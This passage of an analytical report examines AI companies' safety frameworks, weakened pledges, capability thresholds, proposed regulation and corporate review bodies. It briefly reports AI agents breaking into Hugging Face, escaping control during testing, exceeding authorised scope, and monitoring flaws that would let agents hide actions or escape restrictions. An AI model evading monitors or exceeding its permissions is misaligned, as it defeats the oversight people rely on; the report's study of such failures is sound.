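| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
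| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |

The median overall score was 18 percent. A company that copied the best provision from each of its rivals would score 54 percent, so a company at the median could triple its score using provisions that already exist. However, companies outside the leading five had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and the researchers suggest that such companies may find ambitious documents easier to publish because they face less pressure to act on them. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

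The companies were particularly weak on measurable thresholds. Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less for quantifying the level of capability that should trigger a response. In a typical framework, the company promises to act when a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, but doesn't define "meaningful". OpenAI did better on AI systems that improve AI. Its threshold is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. People could disagree about what counts as a generation, but they would know what evidence to look for.

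No company scored above 10 percent for setting a numerical standard that its safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a maximum rate at which users can trick a model into giving forbidden help. Readers of these frameworks can therefore often tell roughly when a company must strengthen its safeguards, but not how strong they must become.

The companies were no more exact about how much risk they would accept. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or badly injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI uses a lower threshold for misuse, of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither gives a probability, so a company that would accept a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster could publish the same definition as one that would accept a one-in-a-million chance.

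OpenAI and Naver each scored 90 percent for having a board-level risk committee, far above the other ten companies. Anthropic scored 25 percent. Its board approves changes to the policy and receives reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, but it has no designated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10 percent or less. OpenAI's committee can review decisions and require reports from management, and the board can reverse a decision. Its executives make ordinary decisions, and they can accept remaining risks and act without consulting the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the decisions. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, which weakens any outside check.

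A company that combined the best available provisions would score 75 percent for governance but only 39 percent for risk analysis and evaluation. The researchers think this is because companies can borrow risk committees and audits from banks and airlines, while some of the methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. This would help explain why people so often respond to alarm by first setting up a committee or review body, which they already know how to do. But the median governance score was only 20 percent, so most companies had not documented much of this easier part either.

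Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended vague commitments as early drafts. He argued that AI companies should develop risk management the way they develop products, by releasing rough versions and improving them, because rigorous methods could take decades to mature. He suggested that critics focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions.

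Some companies made their commitments vaguer or weaker when they revised them, although drafts normally become more exact as their writers learn. Google DeepMind's second framework set one threshold at AI that could, for example, double the 2020–2024 rate of progress in AI research. The third version refers only to acceleration from "historical rates". It also replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout a list of commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether it had learned something or was backing away from its commitments.

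The researchers acknowledge that the scores also have limits. A company gets credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch anything. A company may also do more or less in private than it writes down. xAI, for instance, promised to share its evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. An early draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber attacks, and the final framework, published in August 2025, left them out.

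### Scores for conduct

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to measure whether companies had kept the eight promises they made to the Biden administration. They wrote a detailed rubric for each promise and scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) commits companies to testing their systems before release, sharing information about risks, investing in security and reporting their systems' limitations. It sets no amounts, thresholds or deadlines for any of this, so the researchers had to supply much of the standard themselves.

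The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average, ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. The seven companies that signed first averaged about 69 percent, and the eight that joined two months later averaged about 45 percent. Apple signed last, in 2024. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. Companies averaged 17 percent on that item, and 11 of them scored zero.

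A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to publish security details that could help attackers. Some of the eleven may have had excellent security. But the promise was also flawed, because it gave companies no way to prove they had kept it without making those details public. An outside auditor who sees the details and publishes only a verdict would solve most of this problem.

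The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, asks independent experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies got grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for existential safety, a category that includes companies' plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people.

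These rankings depend a good deal on what the graders count. SaferAI, which scored only the promises in frameworks, put Meta a point above Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Graders who include safety research and test reports count more of Google DeepMind's work, while Meta's framework has firmer wording. None of these grades shows what a company does when a particular promise becomes hard to keep, which can only be learned by following each promise individually.

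### Three promises that weakened

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over the next four years. This pledge was more specific than almost anything in the White House commitments.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the 20 percent of computing power it was promised and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was reorganising the team to integrate the team's work more deeply into its other research,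 which doesn't explain the reported shortfall.

No one was assigned to check the pledge, and its wording was ambiguous. It was unclear whether OpenAI had to give the team its share evenly over the four years or could wait until the fourth. The phrase "secured to date" also fixed the amount at 20 percent of what OpenAI had secured by 2023. As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by then, the pledge covered 20,000, which would be 2 percent of the total once the company had a million. A quarterly figure for the team's chip-hours, confirmed by an accountant, would have shown while the team still existed whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge.

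The second case is a change to the rules themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that its own restraint may do little to reduce the total risk once a rival has released such a system. To make such an adjustment, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

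Requiring OpenAI to announce the change is valuable because making it quietly would then break the commitment. Requiring it to stay ahead of the rival protects less than it seems to. If the rival blocks 60 percent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could drop from 95 percent to 65 and still meet that condition, and a third company could then measure itself against OpenAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found similar provisions at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the fair point that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But when several companies each define acceptable risk by looking at the others, none of their commitments keeps the standard from falling.

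Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pause training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. The third version dropped the commitment to do so regardless of what other developers did. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that some of the strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve without help from governments and the rest of the industry. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

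SaferAI's researchers contrast this change with the unexplained edits at other companies, because Anthropic published extensive reasons for it. Publishing them let outsiders judge the change but didn't make the old promise any more reliable. Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023, so the argument against pausing unilaterally was available when it made the pledge. By 2026, pausing would have meant giving up far more. This reversal is close to what Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts, and it can happen even if the original pledge was sincere.

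### When a threshold led to action

Thresholds have also changed what companies did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards its policy called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards included filters on the model's answers and tighter security around its weights. Anthropic acted as promised without waiting for proof of danger, as a cautious threshold should require. About a week earlier, however, it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual access.

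The most important case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

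On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), that Astra was its first model at that level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. Two days later OpenAI began to release a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

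This is good evidence that a threshold can affect a valuable product. OpenAI publicly applied its most serious label to its flagship model and withheld something that customers would have paid for. It is harder to say whether it kept its promise to halt. The company held back its largest planned training run and restarted it on 28 August, four days before announcing the designation. That pause was long enough only if the safeguards were adequate by then. SaferAI's researchers had found that the framework described security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones, so OpenAI had not specified what would allow it to restart.

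The threshold wasn't the only pressure on OpenAI in August. The company was also tightening controls because its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. In September it paused training again after another incident, and it later shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. So some of the restraint in August might have happened without any framework. The label and the access limits are easier to credit to the threshold, because they followed categories OpenAI had published more than a year earlier.

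### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

The newest commitments come from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei. In June 2026 Anthropic asked AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). The same month Amodei called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). On 30 November he set out a fuller programme in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but argues for slowing down enough to proceed safely.

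He proposes five principles for legislation, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, describes them in detail:

1. Companies must assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before general release. They must also disclose serious incidents.
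2. A government agency, or a third party that the government authorises, must test and audit. The authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society were unacceptable.
3. Companies must accept embedded evaluators.
4. Companies must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. Models at a given level of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities could stop their training or deployment.

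The fourth principle addresses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Amodei points out that this is a matter of degree. For years, AI companies have used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. The wait before each new model helped build another would give people time to study it.

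Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research to improve the capabilities of future models, except for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time.

A wait matters more when new generations of models arrive faster. If a new model takes 180 days to build and the wait adds its full length, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8 percent and a 90-day wait by 50 percent. If AI systems cut the work to 30 days, the 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by nearly half, and the 90-day wait would make it four times as long. A fixed wait therefore causes relatively little delay now and would slow development substantially only if self-improvement speeds up, which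 is when Amodei wants a slowdown. These figures are upper limits, because researchers could continue working with older models during the wait.

Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. It wants to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment first, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others, Mynavi News reported. Anthropic had dropped its written pledge to pause nine months before this delay. It still slowed down without the pledge, but it alone decided when and by how much.

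### OpenAI's proposal the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's much shorter *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes two principles for shared industry standards. The first is to limit how smart AI becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The first of these safeguard checks would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

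The post names a measurement, which is unusual. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word or word fragment that actually comes next at each of *N* places in a text, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave the right word a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.125 in another would have a perplexity of 4 across the two. Perplexity suits a threshold in some ways, because it is a single number that developers already track during training.

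A model's perplexity score depends on the text the developer chooses and on how its software divides words into fragments. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI published its own progress on perplexity, but the figures come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. A neutral laboratory could fix part of this by testing every company's models on a secret text and scoring them per character instead of per fragment. The test would still measure skill at prediction, which is only indirectly related to hacking or deceiving people.

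Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. The five-part test shows which details are missing from the proposal and from Anthropic's measures.

| Proposal | Measurement | Threshold | Action | Date or trigger | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Whether a model "advances the frontier"; no test in the wording | No figure | Keep the model out of capability research | End of training | Anthropic; embedded evaluators in principle |
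| Anthropic's pretraining delay | State of security and alignment | Anthropic's own judgement | Postpone pretraining | January 2027 or later | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | Whether a model has "significantly greater capabilities" | Left to the law or an agency | Keep the model out of capability research for 60 to 90 days | Each such model | A qualified agency |
| OpenAI's proposed standards | Perplexity and other tests | No figures yet | Show that safeguards are sufficient before going further | Crossing each threshold | Not stated |

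The action column is the strongest here, whereas the checker column was the fullest in the White House Accord. The two waits are especially clear because they are set in days, which leaves little to interpret. The threshold column is still weak, because a company could avoid the 14-day wait by deciding that its new model was only a modest improvement. Amodei's legal version would move that decision from the company to an agency, which would also decide when to extend the wait. His most definite proposal therefore depends on a review body with the power to stop.

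### What the critics say

Many critics think the waits are too short. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said that nothing in the proposals would stop AI progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today", Common Dreams reported. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculated that if six more generations of models would take humanity past the point of no return, Anthropic's 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days. The longer wait Amodei wants for every company would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait alone. Amodei would presumably give the reasoning behind the February policy, that a company that slows down alone mostly gives ground to its rivals. He called even the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American laboratories are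 rarely more than a few months apart.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. Their bill would make the required action clear, but someone would still have to define and measure "surpasses".

Another complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm what it has done. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, notes that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. The 14-day rule is similarly hard to check, because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is exempt. The post also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of "more than a month" as a risk to investors, in the stock market listing prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties,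 so the disclosure is some evidence that the delay is real, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether Anthropic has fixed the problems by January.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could specify them tightly enough to stop a determined company from gaming them. He notes that Anthropic already wrote one framework to satisfy a California law and kept a separate one for its own policy. He also worries about testing, because the major laboratories already test their models and a test achieves little if a bad result has no consequences. Amodei's second and fifth principles do attach a consequence, since the authorities could block the model, but deciding which results are bad enough to justify blocking it is harder.

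Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that scientists and regulators don't know how to determine a model's future dangers, so approving models one by one could become "a sort of safety-washing", in which companies continue as before with official approval. This objection applies to both thresholds and review bodies, since they depend on tests that can detect the danger. It applies less to a waiting period, because the wait begins before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous, although people still need to find something useful to examine during that time.

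Industry objections concern power. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that the regulator would be a single point of failure and that Amodei had said nothing about keeping the officials with the off switch honest. He also argued that rules suited to companies with many lawyers would let incumbents shut out new competitors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Limiting the rules to frontier developers spares most small firms, but not one trying to catch up. The concern about officials is more serious for a vague standard than for a fixed waiting period, because an official who can block a model for "unacceptable risk" has much more freedom to favour or punish a company.

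Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He said its lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government to blocking models in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei says he intends to make legislation on his principles one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock suggested that someone write the strong federal bill the essay describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports or opposes it.

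## Company review bodies when a decision was costly

A company and its review body can agree for years without anyone learning whether the body has any influence. The useful cases are those where complying with the body would have meant losing money or time, or giving up a product managers wanted. Four questions help compare these cases: What could the body see? What could it stop? Who could dissolve it or replace its members? What happened when it disagreed with management?

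A company largely determines the first three answers when it designs the body. Schuett and colleagues divide the design into five choices: the body's responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. For instance, a body with no staff and no right to documents will see little, and a committee of employees lasts only as long as senior managers want it to.

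### Google's ethics boards

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board at DeepMind's request. The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that a confidential agreement gave the board control over any artificial general intelligence DeepMind might create. This would have been a great power, but it applied only to a technology that did not exist. Google never published the members' names. Later accounts describe a single meeting, held in 2015 at Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. A few months later, Musk co-founded OpenAI, a competitor.

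DeepMind kept asking Google for more independence, but in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks and that a board made up mostly of Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse it. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could not tell whether Google had broken it, so letting the earlier board lapse did Google little harm.

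Google publicly announced its next board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, in late March 2019. The council had eight members, a plan for four meetings that year and no power over any product. A 2019 report in the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, describes its collapse. Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, declined his seat within days. More than 2,400 employees signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over past comments they considered anti-trans and anti-immigrant. Google then dissolved the council.

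Liz O'Sullivan, who had left another AI company over its military work, thought companies that set up oversight without authority were doing it for publicity. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to serve on the council, disagreed. She thought Google had a practical reason to want advice, because companies worry about liability and need to show that they tried to build products properly. The council closed before it advised on anything, so its history can't settle that argument. Google's employees had more influence than the council. They ended it, and their earlier protests had led Google to drop a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video.

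### Axon and the armed drones

Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an outside ethics board in 2018. The next year the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. The company was not yet selling that feature, so it had no existing sales of it to lose by agreeing.

In 2022, Axon wanted to test drones armed with Tasers, and its ethics board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial with police. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to put such drones in schools. Axon had not consulted the board first, and nine of the 11 members resigned, according to Schuett and colleagues.

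Axon paused the project within days. The resignations probably had more effect than the vote, because they were public and came when many other people were also attacking the plan. Members were paid only about $15,000 a year each, for two formal meetings, so they could afford to leave. But they can resign only once, and the company can then choose new advisers and decide what to show them. Later in 2022, Axon announced a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

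### The joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft gave more power to their joint Deployment Safety Board. Powerful models needed the board's approval before release, but it was difficult to get people to ask for it.

In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. Kokotajlo also said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test.

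Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist* also reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

A third account comes from testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reported in Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". In Hagey's book, which seems to describe the same incident, the model is GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI's top lawyer could not explain where Altman had got the idea.

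Toner had voted to dismiss Altman, and Murati now runs a competing company, so neither is a neutral witness. A jury rejected Musk's suit later in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its original non-profit purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled Murati. Still, the accounts describe the same weakness, and Microsoft's confirmation makes the Indian test hard to dismiss. A board that must approve every release can still miss one if engineers can ship a model without its approval. A technical lock on the release system that only the board could open would have closed this gap.

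The directors of OpenAI's controlling non-profit had much greater powers, and in November 2023 they dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid" with them. Toner later said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

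No AI company's review body has used a stronger formal power than the directors did when they dismissed Altman. The dismissal failed because the directors needed the staff and investors more than those groups needed them. It was not about a particular model, and the directors never publicly gave a detailed reason. They might have kept more support if they could have pointed to a published rule that Altman had broken, though employees with valuable shares would still have had reason to want him back.

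### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's directors created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, two weeks after the leaders of the superalignment team left. Altman was one of its first members, so the chief executive helped oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, became chair. OpenAI said the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

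The committee became harder to remove in 2025. OpenAI wanted to restructure to raise money more easily, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because they oversee charities in their states. In September they wrote to OpenAI's board that the plan was "subject to review" and urged the company to "amplify safety", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* They reached agreements with OpenAI the following month.

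The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes the terms, which require safety and security decisions to come before financial considerations. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation but not on the board of the company it controls. He may still attend all of the company board's meetings and see the AI safety information it receives. The memorandum with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, names only Bonta and Kolter. The committee's other three members sit on the company's board, so they review releases by a company they also direct.

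Kolter said the agreements mostly confirmed powers the committee already had, including the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". According to a statement by Delaware's attorney general, the committee can not only request delays but also require safeguards and halt a release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. This puts the incomplete contracts argument into practice, because the committee can act on a danger that nobody wrote into the rules. OpenAI also can't quietly abolish the committee now without risking a dispute with two states.

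It isn't publicly known whether the committee has ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to say, because its proceedings are confidential. There is good reason to keep the details secret, since explaining a delay could reveal how to misuse a model. A yearly count of delays would reveal much less and would still let outsiders tell an active committee from an idle one. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy group that has often criticised OpenAI, said he was "cautiously optimistic", especially if the committee could hire staff, but that the commitments could either matter a great deal or turn out to be only words on paper.

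In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release. The committee had the power to make this costly decision, but it is unclear whether it did. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the public explanation, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* does not mention the committee, whose members may have insisted on the delay, approved it, or simply heard about it. The staff who supply such a committee with evidence may also have changed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

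On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that the July breach of Hugging Face resulted from a culture that put growth ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit whose board includes the committee's chair. A company spokesman said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory has found, and pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

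The suit suggests that the official who helped secure the committee's position did not consider it enough. It also points to a gap in the committee's powers. The power Kolter described applies to releases, but the breach happened during a test, months before the public could have used the models involved. If AI models are increasingly dangerous before release, the committee also needs the power to stop training and internal use.

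### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave its outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, power over who sits on the board instead of over products. The Trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it can't dismiss the chief executive, but it could replace enough directors to form a board that would. Because this power comes with a share, it is generally easier to enforce than a right under an ordinary contract, for which a court may only award compensation.

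The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. There should be five, with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health.

Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public in November 2026 added a second centre of power. Its seven founders control Founder LLC, which has 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. A majority of the founders decides how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four people can outvote all the other shareholders. After the offering, each founder also has about 1.6 percent of the total vote through personal shares, according to Financial Express, which gives the seven about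 61 percent if they all agree.

This protects Anthropic well against investors who want it to take more risks for profit. Anthropic warns them in its prospectus that it may delay or give up opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. The arrangement protects it less against the founders' own mistakes. Because the trust controls most board seats, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having a fully independent nominating committee, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is a founder, but the share offering included a proposed $3 million purchase by Liddell, which would increase his stake in the company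 whose risks he oversees.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the rating project AI Lab Watch, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, and a large enough majority of shareholders could apparently change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The founders' votes make it less likely that outside investors could force such a change, but they also give the founders great influence over whether one happens.

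The trust's most obvious test so far came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Earlier versions of the safety policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust. No disagreement between the trust and management has become public, which could mean the trustees were persuaded or had little influence. Their main power, replacing the board, is a drastic response to one policy change or one premature release, and they have no smaller power, such as a right to delay a model for 30 days. Like OpenAI's directors in 2023, they would also need the employees to accept the result.

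### What the designs have in common

| Body | What it could see | What it could stop | Who could end or refill it | What happened in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's promised board | Unknown | Reportedly, use of a future technology | Google, in practice | The board lapsed |
| Google's 2019 council | Nothing before it closed | Nothing | Google | It closed before advising |
| Axon's ethics board | What Axon showed it | Nothing | Axon | Axon overrode it; nine resigned; Axon paused |
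| Joint Deployment Safety Board | What staff submitted | Releases | OpenAI and Microsoft | At least one test bypassed it |
| OpenAI's directors in 2023 | Mostly what managers told them | Anything, including the chief executive's employment | Formally, the directors | They lost within five days |
| Safety and Security Committee | Briefings and board papers | Releases | OpenAI's directors, within the 2025 agreements | Confidential |
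| Long-Term Benefit Trust | What Anthropic shares with it | No single model; it can replace most directors | Trustees choose successors; shareholders may be able to change the terms | None known |

Giving a body more formal power did not make it reliable. Axon could ignore its board because the board only advised. The joint safety board could block releases, but it risked being bypassed. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, but when they did, the people who depended on him forced them to reverse the decision. A company that wants a body to resist pressure therefore has to decide what the body may veto, make the veto hard to avoid, and make the members hard to remove.

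Meta's Oversight Board has unusually strong protection. Its decisions about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram bind the company, and Meta initially paid $130 million into a separate trust to fund it. But the board could not overrule changes to the rules for all posts. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later complained that the company had announced the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure.

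The table shows that these bodies were weakest in their access to information. Almost all of them depended on management for it, which is a particular problem when management is the other party to the dispute. Embedded evaluators are an attempt to fix this.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to having them whether or not its competitors did. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access" to its systems. His promise is more testable than most, because anyone who has worked there knows what an employee can open, read and ask.

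OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that would have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another could have let OpenAI's coding agents escape their security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions.

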